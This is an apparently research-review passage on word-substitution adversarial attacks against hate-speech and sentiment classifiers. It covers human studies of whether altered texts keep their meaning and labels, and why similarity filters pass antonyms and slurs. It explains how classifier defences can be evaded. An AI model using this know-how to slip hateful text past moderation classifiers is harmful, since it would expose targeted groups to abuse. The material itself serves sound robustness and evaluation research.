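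The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* distinguishes content theories, which attribute a slur's derogatory force to something the word expresses, from deflationism, which denies that slurs have any specifically derogatory content. In the simplest content theory, contempt is part of the word's meaning, so a slur means roughly "a member of this group, and contemptible for it".

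According to other content theories, known as pragmatic theories, a slur conveys a description, an attitude or an allegiance to an ideology indirectly rather than through its literal meaning (Jeshion, 2026). It can do this by presupposition, in which the speaker takes something for granted. "She stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke, and someone who uses a slur may similarly presuppose that the group deserves contempt. A slur can also work by implicature, in which the listener infers something from the speaker's choice of words. If the speaker chose the slur when a polite name was available, the listener can infer something about the speaker's attitude.

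The rival accounts explain why slurs offend without appealing to their content. According to prohibitionism, which Jeshion attributes to Anderson and Lepore, a slur offends because using it breaks a taboo on the word. According to word associationism, it offends because of the psychological effect of hearing the word. Stojnić and Lepore defend leaving content out of the explanation by arguing that no derogatory content matches the way slurs offend.

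The dispute affects how to classify a swap between a slur and its neutral counterpart. If a content theory is right, the swap changes what the sentence conveys, and a careful reader should find that the meaning was not preserved. If prohibitionism is right, the content stays the same and the slur offends only because it breaks a taboo. The swap would then be one of the rare substitutions that can change the label without changing the meaning, and human reviewers who checked only the meaning could pass the text. On either account, a slur can make an otherwise harmless sentence hateful.

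Foster (2024), in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, rejects the assumption that a slur and its neutral counterpart pick out exactly the same people. Foster compares them to "chick flick" and "romantic comedy", which people apply to overlapping sets of films because the stereotypes behind the terms overlap. Some viewers, though, would call a film a romantic comedy without calling it a chick flick. If slurs work the same way, replacing one with its neutral counterpart can also slightly change whom the sentence is about.

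Text that contains a slur is not necessarily hateful. Vidgen and colleagues point out that some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, and that people repeat slurs when they argue against hate. Classifiers often mislabel these uses as hateful.

An attack that starts from hateful text usually replaces a slur with a neutral name. If the rest of the sentence is hostile, the text will probably still be hateful after the swap. If the slur was the only hostile word, the swap removes the hate, and the classifier is right to stop flagging the text.

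### A slur in a compliment

Sinha and colleagues studied whether training on attack-generated texts protects classifiers against human attackers. They ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on texts from the second round of Vidgen and colleagues' collection, gave each altered text the label of its original, and then judged whether that label was still correct.

One original text, labeled "not hateful", said that Black people are "super clean". BERT-Attack replaced "black" with a racial slur and "super" with "fabulous". The researchers judged that the inherited label was now wrong. They suggest that the model behind the attack may have treated the slur and the neutral name as interchangeable because it had learned that both refer to the same people.

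The common filters would probably not stop this swap, because the slur can play the same grammatical role as the neutral name, the two are not antonyms, and a sentence-similarity score does not measure contempt.

Two classifiers gave different results for the altered sentence. One, trained on the collection's first round, classified it as not hateful, which matched the inherited label. The other, trained on both rounds, classified it as hateful. An automatic evaluation would count the second result as a mistake, although it matched the human judgment.

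In the same original text, TextFooler replaced "black" with a dated term that many people now find offensive. The researchers kept the original label, but noted that whether the term is pejorative depends on context and that they could have decided the other way.

Sinha and colleagues print eleven BERT-Attack examples from the hate-speech data. They judged the inherited label correct in seven, wrong in two and unclear in two. The sample is far too small to give a rate, and the researchers did the judging themselves. One of the unclear texts originally contained the phrase "the most kind ethnic group", used sarcastically to demean that group. BERT-Attack changed this to "the most types racism grouping", apparently because "kind" can also mean "type". The researchers could not tell whether the altered text was hateful.

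Other examples were real classifier errors. Both attacks replaced "chick" with "dame" in the insult about a woman's personality and race. The altered text kept the group and the insult, and the researchers judged it still hateful, but the classifier trained on the first round missed it.

Sinha and colleagues measured label preservation only on another task, in which a classifier decides whether a statement follows from a short passage. Of the 100 TextFooler texts they checked, 51% still had the correct label. In one failure, the "director" of a film became its "headmaster", so a statement that had followed from the passage no longer did. The 51% figure should not be applied to hate speech, because whether a statement follows from a passage depends on exact facts, and changing a name or job title can be enough to change the label.

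Training on texts from these attacks did little to improve hate-speech classifiers. Sinha and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Adding texts from either attack to the training data raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.78 on test texts from the same round. On texts from the two later rounds, AUC stayed the same or fell by 0.01 to 0.02. Adding texts from their own generator, which imitates attacks written by people, raised AUC to 0.83 on the same round and by 0.02 on each later round.

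The evidence is mixed on whether wrong labels explain the weak result. On the task about statements and passages, another generator in the same study produced even more wrong labels than TextFooler, with only 39% of labels correct, yet its texts improved the classifier more. The share of wrong labels therefore does not reliably predict whether an attack's texts will be useful for training.

### Contrast pairs

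A contrast pair is two texts that differ by a small edit and have opposite labels. Vidgen and colleagues collected about 15,000 of these pairs. Twenty trained annotators worked over four rounds, trying to fool a classifier in each one. In the first round they wrote only original texts. In each later round, half of the entries were originals and half were edited versions with the opposite label.

The annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Their instructions were to keep the text realistic, to make sure it clearly deserved the opposite label, to vary the edits, and to change as little as possible while meeting the other requirements. Common edits included:

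- replacing the target, for example "black people" with "the local council"
- changing a negative remark into a positive one
- negating an attack, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK"
- quoting or commenting on a hateful remark instead of making it

Only some of these edits are one-word swaps, but all can leave most of the text unchanged. For example, adding "not" to a ten-word sentence keeps all ten original words.

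One other annotator checked each edited text. The checker could accept the label, reject it, or flag the text as unrealistic or as having the wrong type or target of hate. An expert reviewed any text the checker rejected or flagged. Three to five people checked each original that had fooled the classifier, and an expert reviewed it if at least two of them rejected or flagged it. Counting both originals and edited texts, experts reviewed 760 cases in the second round, 981 in the third and 967 in the fourth.

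Vidgen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement explained in a later section, of 0.815 for only the original texts in the second round, which they call extremely high. Alpha fell to 0.55 in the third round and 0.52 in the fourth. By then the annotators were taking inspiration from real hateful posts, and implicit hate had become more common, with animosity rising from 15% of hateful texts in the second round to 24% in the third. Vidgen and colleagues note that this type tends to produce more disagreement.

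Vidgen and colleagues give no alpha for the edited texts, so the figure of 0.815 does not measure agreement on the contrast pairs. The evidence for those pairs is the judgment of the writer and one checker, plus an expert when the checker objected. After finishing the paper, Vidgen and colleagues found 18 edited texts with the same recorded label as their originals, about 0.1% of the pairs. This count only compares recorded labels, so it does not show how often new readers would agree with them.

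Sinha and colleagues marked several of the labels as possibly wrong, including "not hateful" for "Islamic Relief should be banned". Islamic Relief is a charity, so the sentence criticises an organisation. But a reader who had never heard of it could take the sentence as an attack on Muslims.

### What a small edit can show

The contrast pairs show that a small edit doesn't guarantee that the label has stayed the same. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators deliberately reversed the label while changing as few words as they could. If an attack program turned a hateful text into its harmless partner and the classifier stopped flagging it, the program would record a success with a very low share of words changed.

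The pairs do not show how often attacks change the label, because the annotators were trying to reverse it and the programs are not designed to. But even infrequent label changes can make the success rate misleading. Suppose a program makes 1,000 one-word edits to hateful texts, and 900 of the altered texts are still hateful. (These numbers are invented, and a real search tries many edits on each text.) If a classifier correctly stops flagging 80 of the 100 texts that are no longer hateful, and wrongly stops flagging 45 of the 900 that still are, the program counts 125 successes. The classifier was right in 80 of them, or 64%, even though 90% of the edits preserved the label.

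Suppose a better classifier correctly stops flagging 95 of the 100 and wrongly stops flagging 18 of the 900. The program counts all 113 as successful attacks, although the classifier was right in 84% of them. Real errors fall by 60%, from 45 to 18, but the attack success rate falls only from 12.5% to 11.3%.

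## What readers of altered reviews reported

Most studies of how people read the output of word-substitution attacks used film and business reviews, and asked readers whether each review was positive or negative. People need no training to judge a review's sentiment, which makes reviews convenient for large surveys. The percentages from these studies do not apply directly to hate speech, where the label depends on whether the text targets a protected group as well as on its tone. But researchers attack hate-speech classifiers with the same programs, so the review studies show how those programs change a text and which questions to readers reveal the damage.

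### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 378 adult participants. They applied nine attacks to classifiers trained on film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. The attacks produced 25,283 texts that changed the classifier's prediction. For the survey, the researchers chose 3,168 of these texts, none longer than 50 words. They sampled by the share of words changed, in bands of five percentage points up to 40%, so the mix of light and heavy edits may differ from what the attacks normally produce.

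In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant read ten reviews one at a time, five altered and five unaltered, in random order. Nobody saw two versions of the same review. For each review, participants chose a sentiment, judged the grammar, rated the clarity from 1 to 4, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the suspicious words.

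In the second part, participants saw four more altered reviews, learned how many words had changed in each, and had to pick out exactly that many. In the third part, they compared the same four reviews with the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors and whether they had preserved the meaning.

Participants chose the sentiment of each altered review before seeing its original, so the original could not influence their answer. People who come across an altered post on social media also read it without having seen the original.

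### Why the unaltered reviews matter

Participants gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals, so they disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of the attacks when they describe the remaining 28.14% of altered reviews as ones that people would put in a different class from the original.

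Some of that disagreement comes from the labels themselves. Hauser and colleagues explain that the Yelp labels depend on how many stars the reviewer gave, which a reader can't always guess from a lukewarm paragraph. Other mismatches are probably slips. Language skill doesn't seem to matter much, since native speakers matched the dataset's labels on altered reviews about as often (70.7%) as people with limited English (72.4%).

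Without the unaltered reviews, all of this background disagreement would count against the attacks. Subtracting it leaves a drop of 16.92 percentage points. The subtraction slightly understates the effect, because an edit can also push a reader who would have disagreed with the dataset into agreeing with it. Suppose an edit reverses a reader's answer with probability r, whatever that answer would have been. Then

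0.8878 (1 − r) + 0.1122 r = 0.7186,

which gives r ≈ 0.22. On this simple assumption, the attacks changed the reader's answer in about 22% of cases.

The same control is at least as important for hate speech. Suppose readers call 70% of the altered posts hateful. If they call 95% of the originals hateful, the attack has removed the hate from many posts, but if they call only 75% of the originals hateful, most of their disagreement with the dataset's labels was there before the attack.

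### Differences between the attacks

The averages hide large differences between the nine attacks:

| Attack | Sentiment matches the dataset | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
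| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |

Each attack's sentiment figure is based on roughly 90 to 230 readings, so the margin of error is about 5 to 7 points. The figures for the four attacks above 80% did not differ significantly from the figure for the unaltered reviews.

Participants chose the original label for reviews altered by BAE and CLARE little more often than the 50% expected from guessing. They had to choose between positive and negative, so reviews that no longer expressed a clear opinion would also score about 50%. The result therefore doesn't mean that the attacks reversed the sentiment of half the reviews.

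The ranking fits the way each attack finds candidate words. BAE and CLARE, which mask the original word in the language model's input, did worst. BERT-Attack, which leaves the word unmasked, did better. TextFooler and FGA, which use the corrected word vectors, did better still.

TextFooler's 85.9% is still a poor predictor of label preservation in hate speech. Filtering out antonyms prevents the most obvious way to reverse a review's sentiment, but it doesn't prevent substitutions that soften an insult or remove the reference to the target group.

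The attacks preserved the reviews' meaning less well than their sentiment. Participants rated how well meaning was preserved on a four-point scale, where 2 stood for "somehow" preserved and 3 for "almost". The average rating was 2.11, and even the best attack, FGA, reached only 2.67. Reviews altered by the Kuleshov attack kept their sentiment nearly as often as unaltered ones, but participants gave them 2.09 for meaning.

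### Signs of a computer's hand

Participants judged 60.33% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Morris and colleagues had found nearly the same rates in an earlier test of TextFooler on short film reviews, in which different participants flagged 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the originals.

People were worse at locating the changes. Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues marked 45.28% of the altered words in the reviews they suspected. They found 52.38% when they knew how many words to look for.

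Unclear writing was a strong cue that a review had been altered. The average clarity rating was 2.60 for altered reviews and 3.44 for originals. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated very clear.

The grammar results are puzzling. According to the paper, participants suspected 44.6% of the altered reviews in which they saw grammar errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. As reviews were altered more heavily, participants also reported fewer errors, while an automatic grammar checker found more. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people perceive grammar differently from the software.

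A mix-up in coding the answers would explain both results more simply. The question asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, participants suspected 73.0% of the reviews they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct, as one would expect. The side-by-side question is safer to rely on because it asked directly about new errors, and participants reported them in 40.6% of the altered reviews.

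Participants found reviews with more changed words more suspicious, less clear and further from the original meaning. But the share of changed words had no detectable effect on whether participants gave the dataset's label.

### Asking about meaning

Readers' answers about meaning depend heavily on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues criticise earlier studies for asking people how similar two texts are. Two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even if one praises a film and the other condemns it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, offers a ready-made form with this similarity question.

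Judges rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The pass mark was an average of 4, which stands for "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, so neither attack preserved meaning by this standard. Ten people rated each pair of texts, and on average only about five picked the most common answer.

In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues asked workers directly whether replacing a word preserved a sentence's meaning. Many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" did, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers added a warning with an example, and mixed in test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to catch careless work.

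They then collected ratings of individual swaps from four attacks on classifiers of Yelp reviews and news. For each attack, workers rated 100 pairs of words on their own and another 100 in a short passage, from 1 to 7. A score of 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved.

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, words in context | Swaps above 5, words alone | Swaps above 5, in context |
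|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

Context changed readers' ratings most for PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet without checking which sense of the word the sentence uses. Its swaps often look reasonable as word pairs but are wrong in the sentence. BERT's suggestions scored slightly higher in context but remained poor. BAE's low scores also show that its strict sentence-similarity threshold achieved little.

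Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in a text would pass. If a share q of swaps passes and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, the estimate is

P(all swaps pass) = Σ p(i) qⁱ.

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a text with one swap passes 24% of the time, a text with two swaps 5.8% of the time, and a text with three 1.4% of the time. Overall, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's pass, which is the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

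Nobody rated complete texts, and the estimate treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues think the true share is even lower, partly because people become less willing to accept a text as the changes add up. But the standard is strict, since a single swap with an average score of 4.9 disqualifies the whole text.

The figure is even weaker evidence about labels. TextFooler's estimated 4% for meaning and its 85.9% for sentiment in the larger survey can both be right, because readers answered different questions about different texts.

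### Whether the swaps are synonyms

The low ratings raise the question of how many substitutes are synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked this against WordNet, without human judges. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", for instance, "commend" is a synonym for the right sense of "recommend", while "urge" is a synonym for a different sense, as in recommending that people not travel.

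Of the 26,600 PWWS swaps examined in 4,140 news texts, only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, so one would expect it to do well on this test.

The other sources did worse. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed in a set of news texts. The corrected word vectors supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense per word. BERT supplied 0.14 with the original word visible and 0.08 with it hidden. Between 27 and 29 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

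Antonyms were rare, with fewer than 0.1 per list for either BERT method. This is compatible with the damage BERT-based attacks did to reviews, because reviews depend on adjectives that have antonyms, while news stories contain many names and nouns that don't. The search also favours the candidate that moves the classifier's score most. For a sentiment classifier that will often be the antonym, so even a rare antonym can end up in the altered text.

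WordNet is a strict standard because a word it doesn't list as a synonym can still keep a review negative or a post hateful. Chiang and Lee also relied on software to identify the intended sense of each word, and that software can make mistakes. Their study therefore explains why readers found that so much meaning was lost, but it can't show how many labels changed.

The study also tested the usual similarity filters. The researchers replaced between one and ten words in each news text with words of a single type and measured sentence similarity. The score fell at almost the same rate for antonyms as for synonyms. Even with random common words, it stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, close to the thresholds that many attacks use. Word-vector similarity separated antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly, but it was poor at separating synonyms for a word's intended sense from synonyms for its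 other senses.

### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set the stricter thresholds that cut TextFooler's success rate. They asked people about word pairs of varying similarity and chose 0.9 as the minimum word-vector cosine. They then produced altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that the texts had kept their meaning. For the added grammar check, they used LanguageTool, an open-source program.

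| Reviews | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

With the new texts, judges' accuracy at telling altered reviews from originals also fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The word threshold had the largest effect on the attack's success. When the researchers removed only that threshold, the attack again succeeded on 53% to 87% of reviews.

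The new success rates come from an attack limited to the safest swaps, so they don't measure the share of TextFooler's original successes that were valid. Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds also exclude many swaps that people accept, because acceptable swaps occur at lower similarities too. The new rates are therefore weak evidence of how many rejected texts kept their label.

Chiang and Lee also object that a high threshold favours other forms of the same word over true synonyms, because their vectors are very similar. In one of the altered reviews that Morris and colleagues print, the only change is from "film" to "films". Such swaps are often ungrammatical, and LanguageTool misses many of them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into correct news sentences, it reported only 0.97 errors per sentence.

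For testing a hate-speech classifier, this objection matters less, because a wrong plural or verb ending hardly ever changes whether a text is hateful.

### People as attackers

The substitutes may be poor because the programs are flawed or because the task itself is hard. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by having people make the substitutions. Forty-three crowdworkers edited 170 IMDB reviews. They could only replace single words and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. A web page highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed the classifier's new score after each change.

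The researchers ran four attack programs on the same reviews. On average, three to four other crowdworkers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of each version. The last column of the table is the product of the previous two and estimates the human-checked success rate.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Human-checked success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
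| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The last column is approximate because Mozes and colleagues excluded 80 texts with an exactly neutral average rating. The edits may have removed the sentiment from some of these texts.

People did not make better substitutions than the programs. In an earlier exercise, when the workers were free to ignore meaning and grammar, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time, so the restrictions greatly lowered their success rate. They may also have followed the feedback on the page, which showed how far the classifier's score had moved but not whether the review still had the same sentiment.

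Successful human attacks needed an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 293 for BAE and 515 for TextFooler, although the human figure excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting. People added grammar errors to 34.7% of the reviews, while BAE added them to 92.4%. Among successful attacks, readers found human and machine edits about equally natural.

Checking a random sample of edits instead of the successful ones is misleading, because successful edits preserved sentiment less often. Human edits kept the review's sentiment in 90% of cases where they failed to change the classifier's prediction, but in only 58% of cases where they succeeded. For BAE, the figures were 97% and 82%.

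BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of its successful reviews here but matched the dataset's label on only 55.4% in the larger survey. The most likely reason is that Mozes and colleagues used full IMDB reviews, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words. In one of the long reviews, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the phrase's meaning. Readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest was so negative. Social-media posts are short and contain fewer such clues, so 55.4% is probably the better guide for them.

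*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) presents a tool that suggests which words to change and what to replace them with, and lets a person choose. In a pilot with 532 altered film reviews, the texts that a person had helped to write scored higher for grammar and plausibility than those from programs alone. This is weak evidence, because the two researchers wrote and rated the texts themselves. They had also prepared the tool for abusive comments, but the pilot did not cover these.

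### The high discard rate in AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report a much worse result in *Adversarial GLUE*. They built AdvGLUE, a set of altered texts for testing language models, and asked five annotators to label each candidate text. They kept a text only if at least four annotators gave it the same label as the original. About 90% of the candidates failed this test.

The strict rule explains only a small part of this. If annotators answered independently and each matched the original label 88.78% of the time, the larger survey's rate for unaltered reviews, about 90% of texts would pass. At the survey's rate for altered reviews, 71.86%, about 57% would pass, which is still far above 10%.

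The rest must come from differences in the material. AdvGLUE covers five tasks, and only one is sentiment. In three others, the label depends on whether one text follows from another or answers a question, so changing a single fact can change the label. Its 14 attack methods also include misspellings and rearranged sentences. Wang and colleagues also showed annotators only texts that had fooled three different classifiers. A text whose label has changed is especially likely to pass that filter, because good classifiers should all predict the new label and so appear to be fooled. The 90% is therefore a reason to distrust unchecked attack output in general, but it would be a mistake to use it as a rate for hate speech.

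### Later checks

Later studies have used similar questions with fewer readers. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used the criteria from the 378-person survey to compare TextFooler and BAE with substitutions from a large language model, but had only two evaluators. For *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers judged 100 altered instructions for language models and found at least 85% acceptable in meaning. That sample included misspellings, which readers can often correct in their heads, and the researchers had tuned their word-level attacks to preserve meaning.

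Language models might make larger checks affordable. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave several models and three English teachers the same instructions for rating stories and the output of attacks. They report that the models also gave higher ratings to the texts the teachers rated higher. On individual stories, though, the correlation between the teachers and one of the stronger models was only 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the quality being rated and who wrote the story. Today's models are much more capable, but a human-checked success rate requires a judgment on each text, and agreement on which group of texts is better does not establish agreement on each one.

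## Hateful and offensive tweets: how many altered texts keep their meaning

Reviews give only indirect evidence of what a word-substitution attack does to abusive text. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) attacked 1,000 texts from each of four datasets: tweets labelled hateful or not, tweets labelled offensive or not, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and Yelp business reviews. Readers judged whether each altered text kept its meaning, but not whether a hateful tweet was still hateful.

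### The experiment

The researchers ran both TextFooler and the stricter version of it that Morris and colleagues had built, using three similarity filters with each. Two of the filters, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, were common choices. BERTScore compares texts using the vectors that BERT produces for their words. The third filter was the researchers' own encoder.

For each combination of attack, filter and dataset, five annotators compared up to 100 altered texts with their originals. The annotators were native English speakers or held a C2 certificate, the highest level for learners. They could search online for slang and cultural references, and nobody told them which text in a pair was the original.

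They rated how similar the two texts were in meaning, with 1 for very different, 2 for slightly different, 3 for slightly similar and 4 for very similar. Herel and colleagues averaged the scores and counted a pair as similar if the average was at least 2.5.

This standard is lenient because a pair passes even if all five annotators find the two texts only "slightly similar". Annotators were also told to ignore typos and grammatical mistakes, so the scores are a poor measure of style. One film review pair averaged 3.8 even though "stunning acting" had become "stun acting".

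### Why encoders place antonyms close together

The usual filter let through a TextFooler attack that changed "one of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" to "one of the worst". The annotators gave that pair an average score of 1.25.

Herel and colleagues attribute this to how the encoders are trained. The Universal Sentence Encoder learns partly by predicting which sentences occur near each other. "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" can both follow "We went to the cinema last night" and precede "I told all my friends". If two sentences have similar neighbours, similar vectors will predict those neighbours well. The training pushes the vectors apart only where the neighbours differ, for example when the next sentence is "I want my money back". BERT's training likewise tends to produce similar vectors for words that fit the same gaps.

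The researchers illustrate the problem with two changes to one sentence:

| Change to "This movie is so good" | Universal Sentence Encoder | Their encoder |
|---|---|---|
| "good" becomes "bad" | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| "good" becomes "tasty" | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The Universal Sentence Encoder gives a slightly higher similarity score to the sentence with the opposite meaning than to the one that is still praise. "Tasty" is an odd word for a film, so this is an imperfect test. But Chiang and Lee's experiment on news texts gave a similar result, with similarity scores falling about as fast for antonyms as for synonyms.

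The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The Universal Sentence Encoder also learned from human-labelled sentence pairs, including pairs of contradictory sentences, but it still didn't separate "good" from "bad" well enough. The researchers' encoder differs from it in size and design as well as training, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

### An encoder built from classifiers

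Herel and colleagues call their encoder the Semantics-Preserving Encoder, or SPE. It combines small classifiers that learned from labelled examples. A classifier that separates good reviews from bad ones has to treat "good" and "bad" differently, so its internal vectors for the two sentences should be far apart. SPE takes the vector that each classifier C₁, …, C_N produces for a text x and averages them:

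e(x) = (1/N) Σ Cₖ(x).

It then computes the standard cosine similarity between the averages for the original and altered texts, and accepts the altered text if the similarity is above 0.95.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "This movie is so good" the vector (3, 1) and "This movie is so bad" the vector (−3, 1), while a topic classifier gives both sentences (5, 3). Averaging the two vectors for each sentence gives (4, 2) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8, so SPE rejects the swap. The topic classifier alone would give a cosine of 1.

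The real encoder has seven classifiers, each producing ten numbers per text. Two predict whether one statement follows from another, and two classify the sentiment of film and Yelp reviews. The others predict whether a sentence is grammatical, which of six emotions a tweet expresses, and how good a question on the programming site Stack Overflow is. Adding more classifiers made the encoder worse. One that distinguished formal English from slang did harm because its labels did not require it to separate synonyms from antonyms.

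This dependence on labels is also a limitation. Separating two words of praise that mean different things does little to improve a sentiment classifier. With SPE as the filter, "an original gem about an obsession with time" became "an original topaz about an obsession with jours". The new phrase still sounds vaguely approving, but annotators gave it an average rating of only 1.6.

None of the seven classifiers was trained to recognise hate speech. The emotion classifier may help SPE detect when an edit removes anger, but no classifier in the set specifically trains it to detect when an edit removes or replaces the target group.

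### The real attack success rate

Herel and colleagues report a "real attack success rate", which is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of rated pairs that human annotators accepted as similar in meaning.

TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder changed the classifier's verdict on 75.4% of offensive tweets. The annotators accepted 27 of the 100 pairs they rated, so the attack's success rate is 0.754 × 0.27, or 20.4%, when only accepted pairs count.

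The table gives the results for both tweet datasets. The numbers of accepted pairs follow from dividing the real rate by the plain one.

| Tweets | Attack | Filter | Attack success rate | Real rate | Pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | TextFooler | Universal Sentence Encoder | 75.4% | 20.4% | 27 of 100 |
| Offensive | TextFooler | BERTScore | 64.2% | 18.6% | 29 of 100 |
| Offensive | TextFooler | SPE | 68.3% | 30.7% | 45 of 100 |
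| Offensive | Stricter version | Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Offensive | Stricter version | BERTScore | 5.4% | 5.4% | 47 of 47 |
| Offensive | Stricter version | SPE | 11.7% | 9.1% | 78 of 100 |
| Hateful | TextFooler | Universal Sentence Encoder | 69.1% | 27.0% | 39 of 100 |
| Hateful | TextFooler | BERTScore | 65.8% | 37.5% | 57 of 100 |
| Hateful | TextFooler | SPE | 65.6% | 45.9% | 70 of 100 |
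| Hateful | Stricter version | Universal Sentence Encoder | 2.6% | 2.4% | 21 of 23 |
| Hateful | Stricter version | BERTScore | 5.7% | 5.7% | 51 of 51 |
| Hateful | Stricter version | SPE | 10.8% | 9.8% | 88 of 97 |

The success rate counts changes in the classifier's predicted label in either direction, so the figures for "hateful" tweets may include harmless tweets that the classifier began to flag.

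With TextFooler, the plain success rate does not reliably predict the real one. On offensive tweets, the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the highest plain rate, but SPE's real rate was 50% higher than the encoder's. On hateful tweets, BERTScore and SPE had almost the same plain rate, but the annotators accepted 57 pairs with BERTScore and 70 with SPE. That difference is only about as large as the margin of error for two samples of 100. SPE's lead over the Universal Sentence Encoder is well outside the margin on both datasets.

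The tweets are a fairer test of SPE than the reviews are, because two of its classifiers learned from reviews.

The share of changed words was a poor predictor of whether annotators accepted a pair. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, TextFooler changed 17.4% of the words in offensive tweets and 20.9% in hateful ones, but annotators accepted fewer of the offensive pairs.

The annotators accepted most of the texts from the stricter attack, but it produced few. On hateful tweets with BERTScore, the real rate was 37.5% for TextFooler and 5.7% for the stricter attack. The stricter attack therefore missed changes that readers would accept for many tweets, so its low success rate is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

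### Where the 70% figure comes from

In their conclusion, Herel and colleagues write that up to 70% of the sentences from existing attacks should be discarded because they lose their original meaning. They don't say which condition the figure comes from. The real and plain rates imply these numbers of rejected pairs per 100 for TextFooler:

| Texts | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore | SPE |
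|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 73 | 71 | 55 |
| Hateful tweets | 61 | 43 | 30 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 57 | 58 | 31 |
| Yelp reviews | 92 | 92 | 58 |

Among single conditions, the figure is closest to the results for the two common filters on offensive tweets. It could also be an average, since the four results for the Universal Sentence Encoder average 71. It can't be the maximum that "up to" implies, because annotators rejected 92 of the 100 Yelp pairs with either common filter.

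The 70% figure is too high for hateful tweets under every filter tested. The best estimates are 61% with the Universal Sentence Encoder, TextFooler's usual filter, and 43% with BERTScore, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. For the stricter attack, 70% is far too high on both tweet datasets, where annotators rejected at most 22% of pairs.

### What an average can hide

The average score does not always match the majority opinion. If three annotators give a pair 2 and two give it 4, the average is 2.8 and the pair counts as similar, although most annotators found the meanings different. If three give 3 and two give 1, the average is 2.2 and the pair does not count as similar, although most annotators found the meanings similar.

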